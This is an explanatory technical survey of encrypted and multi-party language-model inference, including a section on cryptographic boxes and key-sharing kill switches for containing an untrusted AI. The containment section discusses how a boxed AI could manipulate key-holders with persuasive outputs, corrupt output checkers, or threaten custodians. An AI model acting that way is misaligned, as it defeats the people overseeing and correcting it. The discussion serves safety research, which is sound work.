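A CKKS ciphertext holds many numbers in separate slots. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses settings that allow 32,768 slots. The model Llama-3-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers per token, so one ciphertext can hold the hidden states of eight tokens. The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, or rotate a ciphertext, which shifts every number to a neighbouring slot.

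Those three operations are enough to multiply a vector by a matrix. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], x = (5, 6)

The ordinary product is (1 · 5 + 2 · 6, 3 · 5 + 4 · 6) = (17, 39). To compute it in slots, the server multiplies x by the main diagonal of A, multiplies a rotated copy of x by the other diagonal, and adds the results:

(1, 4) · (5, 6) + (2, 3) · (6, 5) = (5, 24) + (12, 15) = (17, 39)

Packing, the arrangement of numbers in the slots, has a large effect on speed. Before the server can multiply a ciphertext by the model's weights, it must convert the weights into a suitable form. When Fan's team adapted an older packing method called THOR to Llama-3-8B, this conversion took 63.5% of the time for matrix products. Their system, Themis, reuses each converted weight for several ciphertexts. In the model's first layer, this and other changes cut the time for multiplying by the weights from 41.4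 seconds to 5.3 seconds.

Generating text needs a different arrangement, because the server processes only one new token at a time and that token's vector fills an eighth of a ciphertext. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the empty slots with interleaved copies of the vector, so the server needs fewer rotations. It also keeps the key-value cache encrypted and arranges it so that the server can append each new token's keys and values with little computation. Earlier systems had no workable encrypted cache, so they had to reprocess the whole text for every token.

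### Polynomials in place of softmax

CKKS can add and multiply, but softmax also needs exponentials and a division. Designers replace these with polynomial approximations, which use only addition and multiplication. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ fairly well when x is near zero. At x = −0.5 it gives 0.625 and the true value is 0.607, but at x = −5 it gives 8.5 and the true value is 0.007. A polynomial that works over a wider range needs more terms, and so more multiplications and a deeper computation.

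Themis keeps the range small with a method by Cho and colleagues. It uses the fact that doubling all the scores squares the relative sizes of the softmax fractions:

softmax(2x)_i = softmax(x)_i² / Σ_j softmax(x)_j²

Suppose softmax gives two tokens the fractions 0.6 and 0.4. To find the fractions for scores twice as large, the server can square these to get 0.36 and 0.16, then divide each by their sum, 0.52, to get about 0.69 and 0.31. It can therefore divide the original scores by 4, apply a simple polynomial to the smaller numbers, and do this doubling step twice. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two doublings, and the last layer needs five. Themis uses another polynomial for the division in each doubling.

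The designers have to choose the ranges before they see a user's prompt. Fan and colleagues measured the values that arise in ordinary text and widened the ranges by a factor of 1.2. They acknowledge that an unusual prompt could still produce values outside the ranges. The server wouldn't detect this because it can't read the values. The hospital would want to repeat the measurements on medical records.

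A few very large numbers in the hidden states can also widen the ranges needed for all the other values. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduce these outliers with two techniques from ordinary language models. They put fixed public tokens at the start of the prompt, which absorb some of the largest values. They also rotate the hidden states, which spreads a large number over many coordinates, and adjust the weights to compensate.

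### How long a reply takes

Several systems from 2026 run Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, describe a compiler that divides the work among several GPUs automatically. The algorithm in their fastest tests is their own version of the one by Park's team. Prompt time in this table means one pass through the model's layers, before it generates any further text:

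| System | Encrypted input | Hardware | Prompt | Each generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, by Fan and colleagues | 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s | – |
| TurboFHE, by You and colleagues | 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s | – |
| TurboFHE | 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | – |
| Park and colleagues | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s | 34 s |
| Cachemir, by Yu and colleagues | – | GPU | – | Under 100 s |

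The RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card, so we can't rank the methods directly from these times. Park's team also measured the time for one layer and multiplied it by 32, the number of layers in the model. According to You and colleagues, a later version of that system took 116 seconds for a prompt on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, and 20 seconds on eight. TurboFHE took 85.3 seconds on one of the same cards and 21.6 seconds on eight. It also ran the encrypted Llama program from *Cerium* slightly faster than Cerium's own hand-written plan.

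Eight GPUs are far less than eight times as fast as one. Parts of the computation, including chains of bootstraps in softmax, have to wait for others, and the GPUs spend time exchanging data. Bootstrapping doesn't always take the most time. In *MOAI* (2026), a one-token input to Llama-3-8B takes about 24 seconds per layer on average, including 18 for the feedforward network's matrix products and just over 3 for bootstrapping.

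At 34 seconds per token, a 500-token summary of a patient's record would take about 4 hours and 43 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, Llama 3.1 405B would need almost half an hour per token on the same hardware. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 such systems in *SoK* and estimated that encrypted models run roughly 10,000 times slower than unencrypted ones. They consider the approach feasible in principle but impractical for many services where a person is waiting for an answer.

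The encrypted prompts are also short. In the tests above, three of the four systems encrypt only 128 tokens at a time, while a two-page patient record has more than 512. Park's team leaves the other 3,968 tokens readable, which would suit a hospital that wants to compare a brief private note with long public guidelines, but not one that needs to encrypt a full record. Only 20% of the systems in Al Badawi's survey run a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

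Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a prompt's length roughly quadruples that part of the work. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with Mamba, a type of network that carries a running summary of the text, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. It also has the client and server compute the nonlinear steps together. Its 12-layer model processed 2,048 encrypted tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. To use this method, the hospital would need a model built on Mamba.

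### How accurate the answers are

The loss of accuracy seems small. Fan and colleagues tested their polynomials on eight short samples from Wikipedia, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. They ran this test without encryption, so it leaves out the errors that CKKS adds. In a separate check, three encrypted runs all produced the expected next token for a single 128-token prompt.

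You et al. decrypted the final hidden states and found a relative error of 0.00035, but they didn't test the model on tasks. Al Badawi's team reports that good polynomial substitutes preserve high accuracy on tasks for models up to the size of Llama-3-8B. These results are encouraging for single predictions, but in a long reply, one wrong token changes the input to every later prediction. In the GPT-2 experiments, the encrypted model chose a different token at some steps.

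### Whose key encrypts the model

As in *Cerium*, the server in these systems holds the weights in plaintext, which exposes them on a rented cloud. Themis treats the weights as public and requires the user to turn the prompt into vectors before encrypting them. To do this, the hospital would need the embedding matrix, which contains about 525 million of Llama-3-8B's 8 billion weights.

The owner could encrypt the weights too, but if it used the hospital's key, the hospital could decrypt them. If it used its own key, an ordinary scheme couldn't combine the weights with the hospital's encrypted prompt. Multi-key schemes can combine ciphertexts from different parties, but they need more computation, and both parties must cooperate to decrypt anything computed from them. This requirement matches the label {H: H; M: M} on the hidden states, which neither party may read without the other's consent.

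The idea of encrypting the function instead of the data came from research on mobile agents, programs that move between computers to do a job for their owner. A shopping agent might visit several airlines' computers looking for a cheap flight, and each airline could read its instructions or tamper with them. Many researchers assumed that only special hardware could prevent this. In 1998, Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin argued that software could prevent it by having the host computer run an encrypted function.

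They showed how to do this for polynomials. Suppose Alice wants Bob to evaluate her secret function f(x) = 2x² + 3x + 5 on his number, x = 4. She could hide each coefficient by adding a multiple of a secret number, here 101 again:

2 → 709, 3 → 407, 5 → 914

Bob computes with the hidden coefficients and sends Alice the result:

709 · 16 + 407 · 4 + 914 = 13,886

Alice divides by 101 and gets the remainder 49, which is f(4). Bob has evaluated the function without seeing it. Sander and Tschudin used proper encryption, because this way of hiding numbers is easy to break. A language model is also a function with secret coefficients, so a model owner could in principle send encrypted weights to the hospital. But only the owner, like Alice, could read the result, so the owner would have to decrypt each reply and would see the patient's summary.

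Sometimes the host must use the result. An agent that buys a ticket, for example, has to sign the order on the airline's computer, but the airline mustn't get the signing key. Sander and Tschudin proposed combining the signing function with the function that produces the order, so that the airline can produce signatures only on orders the agent's owner would accept. Later cryptographers developed more general ways to release one permitted result from a secret.

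### Functional encryption

If *score* runs homomorphically on values encrypted with the hospital's key, only the hospital can decrypt the safety score. The hospital could pass the score to the auditor, but the auditor would have to trust that it is genuine. Giving the auditor the hospital's key would reveal the patient's record.

Functional encryption provides a key for a single function. Someone holding the key for f can turn an encryption of x into f(x), and learns nothing else about x:

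Decrypt(key for f, Encrypt(x)) = f(x)

Identity-based encryption, which *AgentCrypt* uses, is a simple case in which the function returns the message if the reader has the right role and nothing otherwise.

A small example shows how the key can be so selective. Suppose the auditor may learn 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5 are two secret numbers. A key issuer chooses the random masks 40 and 77 and works modulo 101:

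ciphertext = (3 + 40, 5 + 77) = (43, 82)

key = 2 · 40 + 77 = 157, which is 56 modulo 101

The auditor applies the same formula to the ciphertext and subtracts the key:

2 · 43 + 82 − 56 = 112, which is 11 modulo 101

The answer is correct, since 2 · 3 + 5 = 11. The auditor still can't tell what x₁ is, because every possible x₁ fits some x₂. This toy version needs new masks for each message. Public-key schemes without that restriction exist for weighted sums and for some slightly more complex functions.

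Arbitrary functions are much harder. The known general constructions either limit how many function keys the issuer can hand out or rely on program obfuscation. Even if the score were just a weighted sum of the hidden states, the hospital would still have a problem, because the server would have those states only as CKKS ciphertexts, which a function key for a different scheme can't decrypt.

The issuer holds a master key that can produce a key for any function, including one that returns the whole prompt. Someone who combines several function keys can also learn more than intended. For example, an auditor who can compute both 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ can find x₁ by subtraction.

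### Obfuscated programs

Program obfuscation aims to turn a program into another that does the same thing but reveals nothing about how it works. If obfuscation were practical, the model owner could give the cloud an obfuscated program containing the weights and a decryption key. The program would decrypt the hospital's prompt, run the model and encrypt the reply for the hospital, as an enclave would, but without trusted hardware.

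The ideal version would reveal no more than a locked box into which people can put inputs and from which they get outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. A simplified version of their argument uses two programs that share a long random password α and a secret answer β:

- Program A returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- Program B takes another program as input and runs it on α. It returns 1 if that program answers β, and 0 otherwise.

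Someone who can only submit inputs to A will almost certainly never guess α, so A looks like a program that always returns 0. But someone who has A's code can give it to B, which returns 1. Obfuscating A doesn't change B's output, because the obfuscated version still returns β when given α. The code therefore reveals something that no realistic number of queries would. Barak's team then combined the two programs into one that no obfuscator can protect.

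These programs are contrived, and the proof doesn't rule out obfuscating a particular useful program, but it does mean a model owner can't rely on a universal obfuscator that hides everything. Researchers have since turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. For instance, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1.

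In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to achieve indistinguishability obfuscation under well-studied mathematical assumptions. It is a powerful building block for cryptography, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that a model's weights stay secret. If every program that behaves like the model reveals the weights, the obfuscated program may reveal them too. The known constructions are also far too slow for a program the size of a language model.

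### Putting a whole AI under encryption

Homomorphic encryption normally protects a user's data from a server. Some writers on AI safety have proposed running an AI under this encryption to protect the world from the AI. It would produce only ciphertext, so its outputs would be unreadable until someone with the key decrypted them.

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, considered a highly capable AI that its makers don't trust. They want it to design a second AI that passes an automatic test of safety. He proposed the following procedure:

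1. Encrypt the untrusted AI and run it on a computer kept away from the secret key.
2. Let it write the code of a second AI, which also stays encrypted.
3. Delete the untrusted AI.
4. Run the safety test on the second AI's code under encryption, and decrypt only a single bit, pass or fail.
5. If the code passes, run it under encryption and decrypt only its output. If it fails, decrypt nothing more.

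The argument for the box is a proof by contradiction. If the encrypted AI could detectably affect its surroundings, an observer could distinguish it from an encrypted harmless program, which the encryption is supposed to make impossible. The proof covers the computation on ciphertexts, but Christiano acknowledged that the machine using the secret key could leak it physically, for example as radiation.

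In 2017, Andrew Trask published a tutorial with working code for a small neural network whose weights stay encrypted while it learns from unencrypted data. A thief who copied the network would get unusable weights. The network's predictions are also encrypted, and the key-holder can decrypt individual predictions or the whole network. Trask suggested that this could give people power over a much more intelligent AI, and thought that unlocking only single predictions seemed safer. His network was so small that it demonstrated how the keys would work but didn't test whether they could restrain such an AI.

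*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, divides the key-holder's power among several custodians, who hold shares of the key under a threshold scheme like Shamir's. The AI learns and runs entirely under encryption. Sending it readable data or reading its answers requires enough custodians to agree. An obfuscated program combines their shares so that the complete key never appears in readable form. If the AI behaves badly, the custodians destroy enough shares to make the key unrecoverable. With seven shares and a threshold of four, they would need to destroy four, because the remaining three could not reconstruct the key. They would also have to be sure that nobody had kept copies.

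### The key-holder still has to read something

An AI can do useful work only if someone decrypts its outputs, but a decrypted output can do harm. It might contain a persuasive lie, a faulty design or a program with a hidden function. Encryption prevents the AI from bypassing the key-holder, but it doesn't help the key-holder judge which outputs are safe to read.

Readers raised this objection under Christiano's post. One suggested asking the AI for a textbook on building safe AI, and others discussed how such a book could manipulate its readers. Christiano agreed that letting people read an unrestricted text would defeat the purpose, and wanted to restrict the AI's output instead. If a problem has only one correct answer and a program can check it, the AI can either supply that answer or withhold it. With several correct answers, the AI can influence people by choosing among them.

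The number of possible messages grows exponentially with length. A single bit allows two messages, while a 500-token reply from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens carries up to about 8,500 bits, which allows around 2^8,500. A filter can mechanically check a mathematical proof of that length, but no comparable test exists for whether a patient summary or a piece of advice is harmless.

Other readers worried that the AI would corrupt the program that checks its output. Christiano replied that the checker would receive only a string of fixed length, after the AI had been deleted, and could be simple enough to prove correct. Another commenter suggested using several checkers. If each had an independent 50% chance of containing a flaw the AI could exploit, the chance that two both did would be 25%. A critic answered that nobody could be confident the flaws were independent.

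Christiano thought the scheme's weak point was its safety test, not the encryption. One critic doubted that anyone could write such a test before knowing how to build a safe AI directly. Christiano answered that the untrusted AI could supply a proof along with its design, and that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. He conceded that writing a formal definition of "safe" might be as hard as the original problem. His replies make a good case for using the scheme on narrow questions with checkable answers. The case is much weaker for an AI that writes advice or acts in the world, because the key-holder has to judge outputs that no program can certify.

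A key-holder can also still decrypt a rejected output. One reader pointed out that they might do so out of curiosity, and asked for encryption that lets them open an answer only if it meets set conditions. Functional encryption could do this in principle if the key-holder had only a key for the function "return the answer if it passes the test", though the holder of the master key could still open everything.

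The kill-switch proposal met the same objection. The custodians have to read the AI's decrypted outputs to notice bad behaviour, and a commenter argued that this would make them the weakest link. The post's author agreed that the scheme can't solve this problem and called it a marginal improvement over a physical off switch. Another commenter thought that a switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly as much. Neither the encryption nor the switch would help if an AI won the custodians' trust or threatened them.

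The author replied that encryption, unlike a switch, would make stolen weights useless without the key, and that anonymous custodians would be harder to threaten. The author accepted that the AI might still manipulate people covertly, and recommended using both encryption and the switch. The point about theft is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone being able to recognise a dangerous output.

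*FHE Can't Save Us*, a forum post first published in 2024, argues that encrypting an AI's whole development would be far too slow. It estimates a slowdown of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. Al Badawi's team later estimated 10,000 times for running language models, which is within that range. But the post's formula doubles the overhead with every additional step in the computation, which is too pessimistic for systems that use bootstrapping. For example, Themis ran 32 layers in sequence at roughly 11 seconds each.

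Another objection in the post is that a successful box would give enormous power to whoever holds the keys and controls the tests, since they would decide whether and when to release a very capable AI. The proposed remedy is to divide both the key and the computation among several nations or institutions, which by the post's estimate would make the encrypted system at least another 100 times slower. A commenter proposed using multi-party computation alone, without homomorphic encryption, and expected this to be several orders of magnitude faster.

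## Splitting values among several parties

With homomorphic encryption, one server does all the work on ciphertexts, whereas multi-party computation divides the work among several servers. Each server holds a share of every value, and the servers compute on the shares without combining them.

### Shares that add up to the secret

The simplest method is additive secret sharing. Suppose the hospital wants to hide the number 20 from three servers and does all arithmetic modulo 97. It picks two shares at random, here 50 and 60, and chooses the third to make the total come out right:

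50 + 60 + 7 = 117, which is 20 modulo 97

A server that holds only the share 50 learns nothing about the secret, because any secret could have produced that share. Servers 1 and 2 together also learn nothing about it, since the missing share could be any number from 0 to 96. The servers need all three shares to read the secret, whereas Shamir's scheme lets the designer choose a lower threshold.

The servers can multiply the secret by a public weight without exchanging any messages. If the weight is 3, each server triples its own share:

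3 · 50 = 150 → 53, 3 · 60 = 180 → 83, 3 · 7 = 21

53 + 83 + 21 = 157, which is 60 modulo 97

Addition is just as easy. If the hospital splits a second number, 4, into 1, 70 and 30, each server adds its two shares. The results are 51, 33 and 37, which add up to 24 modulo 97. Each server can therefore multiply its share of a hidden state by a public weight matrix on its own.

### Multiplying two secrets

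If the weights are secret too, the servers have to multiply two shared numbers. Multiplying share by share fails, because (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) contains nine products, and six of them combine numbers that different servers hold.

Donald Beaver published a remedy in 1991. Before the computation starts, the servers receive shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. To multiply x by y, they reveal only the differences α = x − a and β = y − b. Then they use the identity

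x · y = c + α · b + β · a + α · β

Here is the multiplication of 20 by 4, with a = 13 and b = 2:

| Value | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 60 | 7 | 20 |
| y | 1 | 70 | 30 | 4 |
| a | 40 | 30 | 40 | 13 |
| b | 50 | 9 | 40 | 2 |
| c | 20 | 80 | 23 | 26 |
| x · y | 76 | 9 | 92 | 80 |

The servers publish their shares of x − a and y − b, which add up to 7 and 2. Each server then adds 7 times its share of b and 2 times its share of a to its share of c. Server 1 also adds 7 · 2 = 14.

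The published 7 reveals nothing as long as nobody knows a. But each triple can be used only once, because reusing a random mask would reveal the difference between two secrets, as Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out in *FuseFSS*, a system for running language models on two servers. Whoever prepares the triples must also be separate from the servers, since anyone who knows that a is 13 and sees the 7 can add them to get 20. The servers can do without this dealer if they produce the triples together, using heavier cryptography.

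*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids triples by giving each of three servers two of the three shares. Server 1 would hold 50 and 60, server 2 would hold 60 and 7, and server 3 would hold 7 and 50. For each of the nine products, at least one server then has both of the shares it needs to compute it, and a single message from each server turns the results into new shares. However, any two servers can now combine their shares to recover the secret.

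With either method, the servers must wait for each other's messages before starting the next multiplication in a chain. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of message rounds equals the number of multiplications in the circuit's longest chain.

### Comparisons and softmax

Nonlinear steps need even more messages. A server's share of 50 doesn't reveal whether the secret is above or below a threshold, because the total wraps around at 97. Language models depend on such comparisons. GeLU, a common nonlinear function in feedforward networks, is close to 0 for inputs below −4 and returns inputs above 3 almost unchanged. In Dong and colleagues' version, the servers make three hidden comparisons, evaluate two polynomials for the range in between, and use the comparison results to select the right answer. The error never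 exceeds about 0.014.

For softmax, the servers find the largest score, subtract it from all the others, and replace eˣ with (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings. At x = −1 this gives 0.362, compared with the true value of 0.368. Even *embed* requires a lot of computation, because the servers have to compare the secret token with every entry in the vocabulary.

Some systems use garbled circuits for these steps. One party encrypts a logic circuit, and the other runs it without seeing the values inside. According to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), systems usually use shares for matrix products and garbled circuits for the rest. Each AND operation requires 32 bytes of traffic, according to Liu and colleagues, so comparing two 64-bit numbers takes about 2 kilobytes.

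Function secret sharing needs much less communication. A dealer splits a comparison into two keys, one for each server. The servers reveal x + r, where x is the secret value and r is a random mask, and each evaluates its key on that number without further messages. The two results are shares of the answer. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) gives figures for a model that predicts whether a drug binds to a protein. With drug, protein and weights all secret, one prediction needs about 435,000 comparisons. Function secret sharing cuts the communication rounds from 1,727 to 90, and the data each server sends from 481 megabytes to 41.5. Keeping only the drug secret, and redesigning the model to take advantage of this, reduces these figures to 37 rounds and half a megabyte.

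### What each party in the hospital's system sees

Suppose three companies each run one server. The hospital splits its prompt among them, and the model owner splits the weights. The hidden states and the cache then exist only as shares, which fits their label. At the end, the servers send their shares of the reply to the hospital and their shares of the safety score to the auditor. The auditor gets the score without going through the hospital, and no party has a key that opens everything.

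If two of the companies collude, they learn nothing when the values are split into additive shares, but with Dong and colleagues' method they can read the patient's record, the weights and every hidden state. Any system with only two servers has this weakness, and *Silent Guardians* (2026) calls the assumption that the servers won't collude inherent to such designs.

Splitting the weights also increases memory use. In *PUMA*, each share has 64 bits and each server holds two shares per weight, so Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 6.5 terabytes on each server, eight times the size of the ordinary model.

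The hospital and the model owner could instead run a protocol between themselves, as the client and server do in *FESC*, Zhu and colleagues' system combining shares with homomorphic encryption. Collusion would not be a concern, because each would have to reveal its own secret to the other. But the hospital would need substantial computing power and a very fast connection. Ma and colleagues tried a two-party protocol called BOLT on BERT, a small language model from 2018. Processing 128 tokens took five to six minutes and generated 58 gigabytes of traffic.

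### Servers that look and servers that cheat

Most of these protocols assume semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol but may try to infer private values from the data they receive. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, finds existing systems less resistant to malicious servers, which may break the protocol in any way. A server that refuses to send its messages can stop the computation, but the data remains private.

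Cheating can also corrupt the answer. In the multiplication by 3, server 1 could report 54 instead of 53, and the hospital would get 61 instead of 60 without noticing. To catch this, a protocol can give the servers shares of a second number, δ · x, where δ is a secret random factor. A server that changes x by 1 would also have to change the second number by δ to avoid detection, and it can only guess δ. Modulo 97, the guess has a 1 in 97 chance of being right, and real systems make that chance negligible.

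These checks add work throughout the computation. Zhang, Xue and colleagues report in *SMASH* that existing protocols that withstand cheating suffer a "performance collapse" on large models. They attribute this mainly to nonlinear steps, whose traffic grows quadratically, and to resource-intensive conversions between types of shares.

Protocols also differ in how many corrupt servers they can tolerate. An honest-majority protocol is safe while fewer than half of the servers collude, so *PUMA*, which uses three servers, tolerates one. A dishonest-majority protocol keeps its secrets even if all but one collude, but its preparation takes more work. In the 1980s, two groups of cryptographers proved that three or more semi-honest parties with an honest majority can compute any function with unconditional secrecy, meaning that even an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn nothing.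 Two parties alone can't achieve this secrecy even for a single logical AND.

### How long a language model takes

*PUMA* was the first system of this kind to run a model with 7 billion weights. Dong and colleagues gave its speed as about five minutes per token. In their test with an eight-token prompt, LLaMA-7B took 200 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes of traffic to generate one token, and 365 seconds to generate two. If each further token also took 165 seconds, a 500-token summary would take almost 23 hours.

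Longer prompts take longer to process. In *Comet* (2025), models of similar size took over an hour to generate 16 tokens from a 512-token prompt, and communication accounted for more than 90% of the time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about eight minutes per LLaMA-7B token for BumbleBee, a two-party system on ordinary processors, and slowdowns of less than 7% for enclaves.

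Ma and colleagues made a large advance by combining function secret sharing with GPUs:

| System | Model | Hardware and network | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, by Dong and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Three servers in one cloud, 0.1 ms round trip | 8-token prompt, one new token | 200 s |
| Measurement in *Comet* | Llama2-7B | 5 gigabits per second | 512-token prompt, 16 new tokens | Over 60 min |
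| FuseFSS, by Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Two GPUs in one laboratory | One pass over 64 tokens | 8.9 s |
| FuseFSS | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Two GPUs in one laboratory | One pass over 64 tokens | 10.6 s |

On smaller models, accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary version. But the times exclude preparation. The last run in the table used 160 gigabytes of one-time keys and masks, which took another 6.6 seconds to generate. Sending this material from a separate dealer over a link of one gigabyte per second would take 160 seconds. *FuseFSS* also treats the weights as public by default, which reduces the work needed for the matrix products but exposes the model to both servers. The model owner in the hospital's case would have to split the weights and accept a slower system.

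Traffic between the servers grows faster than the length of the text. For the smaller BERT-base, Ma and colleagues measured 0.9 gigabytes at 128 tokens and 6.3 gigabytes at 512. Nonlinear steps still took 42% of the time at 128 tokens, down from 56% in the previous best system. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) also attributes the delay in such systems to nonlinear operations. *PermLLM* (2024) speeds up its protocol by shuffling values, a form of scrambling.

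According to *From Models to Services* (2026), most evaluations still stop at models the size of BERT. An exception is the protocol in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026), which lets a client run Llama 2-70B with 179 megabytes of local storage instead of 140 gigabytes. It applies to models whose weights are already public.

### A box made of several servers

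Multi-party computation could also replace homomorphic encryption in Christiano's plan for containing an untrusted AI. The AI's owner would split its code into shares held by three people. They would run a public interpreter on the shares and return shares of the output, which only the owner could combine. Christiano's proof by contradiction still works, but relies on the secrecy of the shares instead of encryption.

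Advocates of this plan think three-party computation has two advantages over homomorphic encryption. It can be unconditionally secure, whereas homomorphic encryption is secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. It also needs far less arithmetic. A Python demonstration used the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours, and which can in principle run any program. The protected version of a pattern called Breeder 1 took about one second per step, only three times as long as the unprotected version.

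That figure doesn't carry over to a large model. In the demonstration, all three sets of shares were in one Python program on one computer, so no messages crossed a network. Even there, multiplication was slow. A simpler grid that needs only exclusive OR, which counts as addition, ran at 133,000 steps per second, while one that also needs AND, which counts as multiplication, ran at about 4,000.

Ma and colleagues' results give a better estimate of the slowdown. A GPU like theirs can read the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-weight model in about a hundredth of a second, which accounts for most of the time in an ordinary pass over 64 tokens. The protected pass took 10.6 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long. That is much more than a factor of three, though the slowdown may well be a constant factor, as advocates say.

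Putting the computers far apart slows the computation further. The plan's advocates want them at least a kilometre apart, so that no stray signal can carry shares from one to another. Ma and colleagues' projections of how BERT-base would run over slower networks imply about 1,100 rounds of messages for its 12 layers. A 32-layer model with as many rounds per layer would need about 3,000. The computers would then wait 12 seconds per token for messages if each round trip took 4 milliseconds, and five minutes if it took 100.

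Multi-party computation is still faster than homomorphic encryption, which Liu and colleagues estimate requires at least three to four orders of magnitude more computation. The gap between complete systems is smaller. On the same type of GPU, the homomorphic system TurboFHE took about eight times as long as *FuseFSS*, for twice as many tokens. The fastest multi-party protocols also lose the advantage of not needing unproven assumptions, because they use function secret sharing, which relies on them too. Splitting the box across several servers adds a risk that Christiano's box doesn't have, because the people who run the servers could combine their shares and reassemble the AI.

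### Whether independent servers exist

Dong and colleagues ran all three of their servers in Alibaba's cloud. That is reasonable for measuring speed but would give a real hospital little protection. Liu and colleagues argue that such an arrangement doesn't truly distribute trust, because one malicious cloud employee could read the memory of every server. If all the parties trusted the cloud company, they could let it run the whole computation.

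*P²RAG* (2026) cites Signal and Coinbase as real products that divide trust. Signal protects users' recovery data with enclaves from different manufacturers, and Coinbase splits a task between its server and the user's device. The paper also lists reasons separate companies might not collude, including the law, the cost and conflicting business interests. These reasons are plausible for competing cloud providers, though a court order or a shared software flaw could affect both providers.

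*Silent Guardians* suggests using Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds without telling either company about the other. That suits its protocol, in which the servers never communicate. But servers that jointly run a language model exchange gigabytes of data, so each cloud could see where its traffic was going, and the transfer fees would be substantial.

Liu and colleagues propose putting independent servers close together. Competing cloud companies could build small data centres on the same city block, staff them separately, and connect them by fibre. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500. They optimistically estimate that moving from a long-distance network to a fast local one, with software designed for it, could make multi-party computation up to a thousand times faster. In their experiments, redesigning the software made one common framework about ten times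 faster at multiplying a matrix by a vector.

Liu and colleagues knew of no clouds that offered such a service. For now, the companies could place their own servers in a shared building run by a colocation provider, which supplies power and network connections but doesn't control the software. The provider's staff could still attach a device to the memory of every server, as the enclave attackers did. Liu and colleagues suggest guards, or cages that erase a server's memory when someone breaks in, but leave the cages' design to future work.

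## Recovering the prompt from a model's internal state

If the hospital's system encrypts the prompt until *embed* needs it, and each function's code until the program calls it, but leaves the hidden states unencrypted in the operator's memory, the operator could probably read most or all of the patient's record. *Shadow in the Cache* describes attacks that recovered prompts from the key-value cache, and since 2025 several research teams have recovered prompts from hidden states.

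*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model's internal state preserves the whole prompt. Engineers often assumed that recovering the prompt was impossible, because parts of the model seem to destroy information. Each layer normalises its vectors by shifting and rescaling their numbers to a standard range, which turns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) into the same vector. Attention mixes vectors into weighted averages, and an average of 3 could come from 2 and 4 or from 1 and 5. But the possible prompts are a finite set of points in a continuous space, so a layer can merge many vectors without merging any two that come from different prompts.

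### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The theorem concerns the hidden state of the last token after the final layer. Let r(s; θ) be that vector for a prompt s in a model with weights θ. For any two different prompts s and s′,

r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) with probability one

Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The theorem applies to models that process text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It makes three further assumptions:

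- The model's functions are real-analytic, an especially strong form of smoothness. Softmax and the nonlinear functions in the Llama and Mistral models qualify.
- The weights start as random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, which repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the model's errors, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

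A model with one weight shows how the proof works. Suppose it turns prompt A into θ² and prompt B into 3θ − 2. The two collide when

θ² − (3θ − 2) = (θ − 1)(θ − 2) = 0

This happens only if θ is exactly 1 or 2, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting either. With two weights, the collisions would form thin curves on a plane, and with billions of weights they still take up no volume. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. This rule doesn't hold for functions with sharp corners. If the model turned the prompts into max(0, θ) and max(0, 2θ), the prompts would collide for every negative θ.

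Nikolaou and colleagues therefore had to rule out only the case where two prompts produce the same internal state under all possible weights, and one choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to do that. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can make every layer pass the last token through unchanged. If they end in the same token but differ earlier, the weights can make one part of the attention step copy the first differing token into the last position.

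Training almost never pushes the weights onto a collision, because a gradient step almost never flattens a range of possible weights into a thin set. For example, if the loss is θ²/2 and the step size is 0.1, each step replaces θ with 0.9θ. The range shrinks but remains a range, so the probability of landing exactly on a collision stays at zero.

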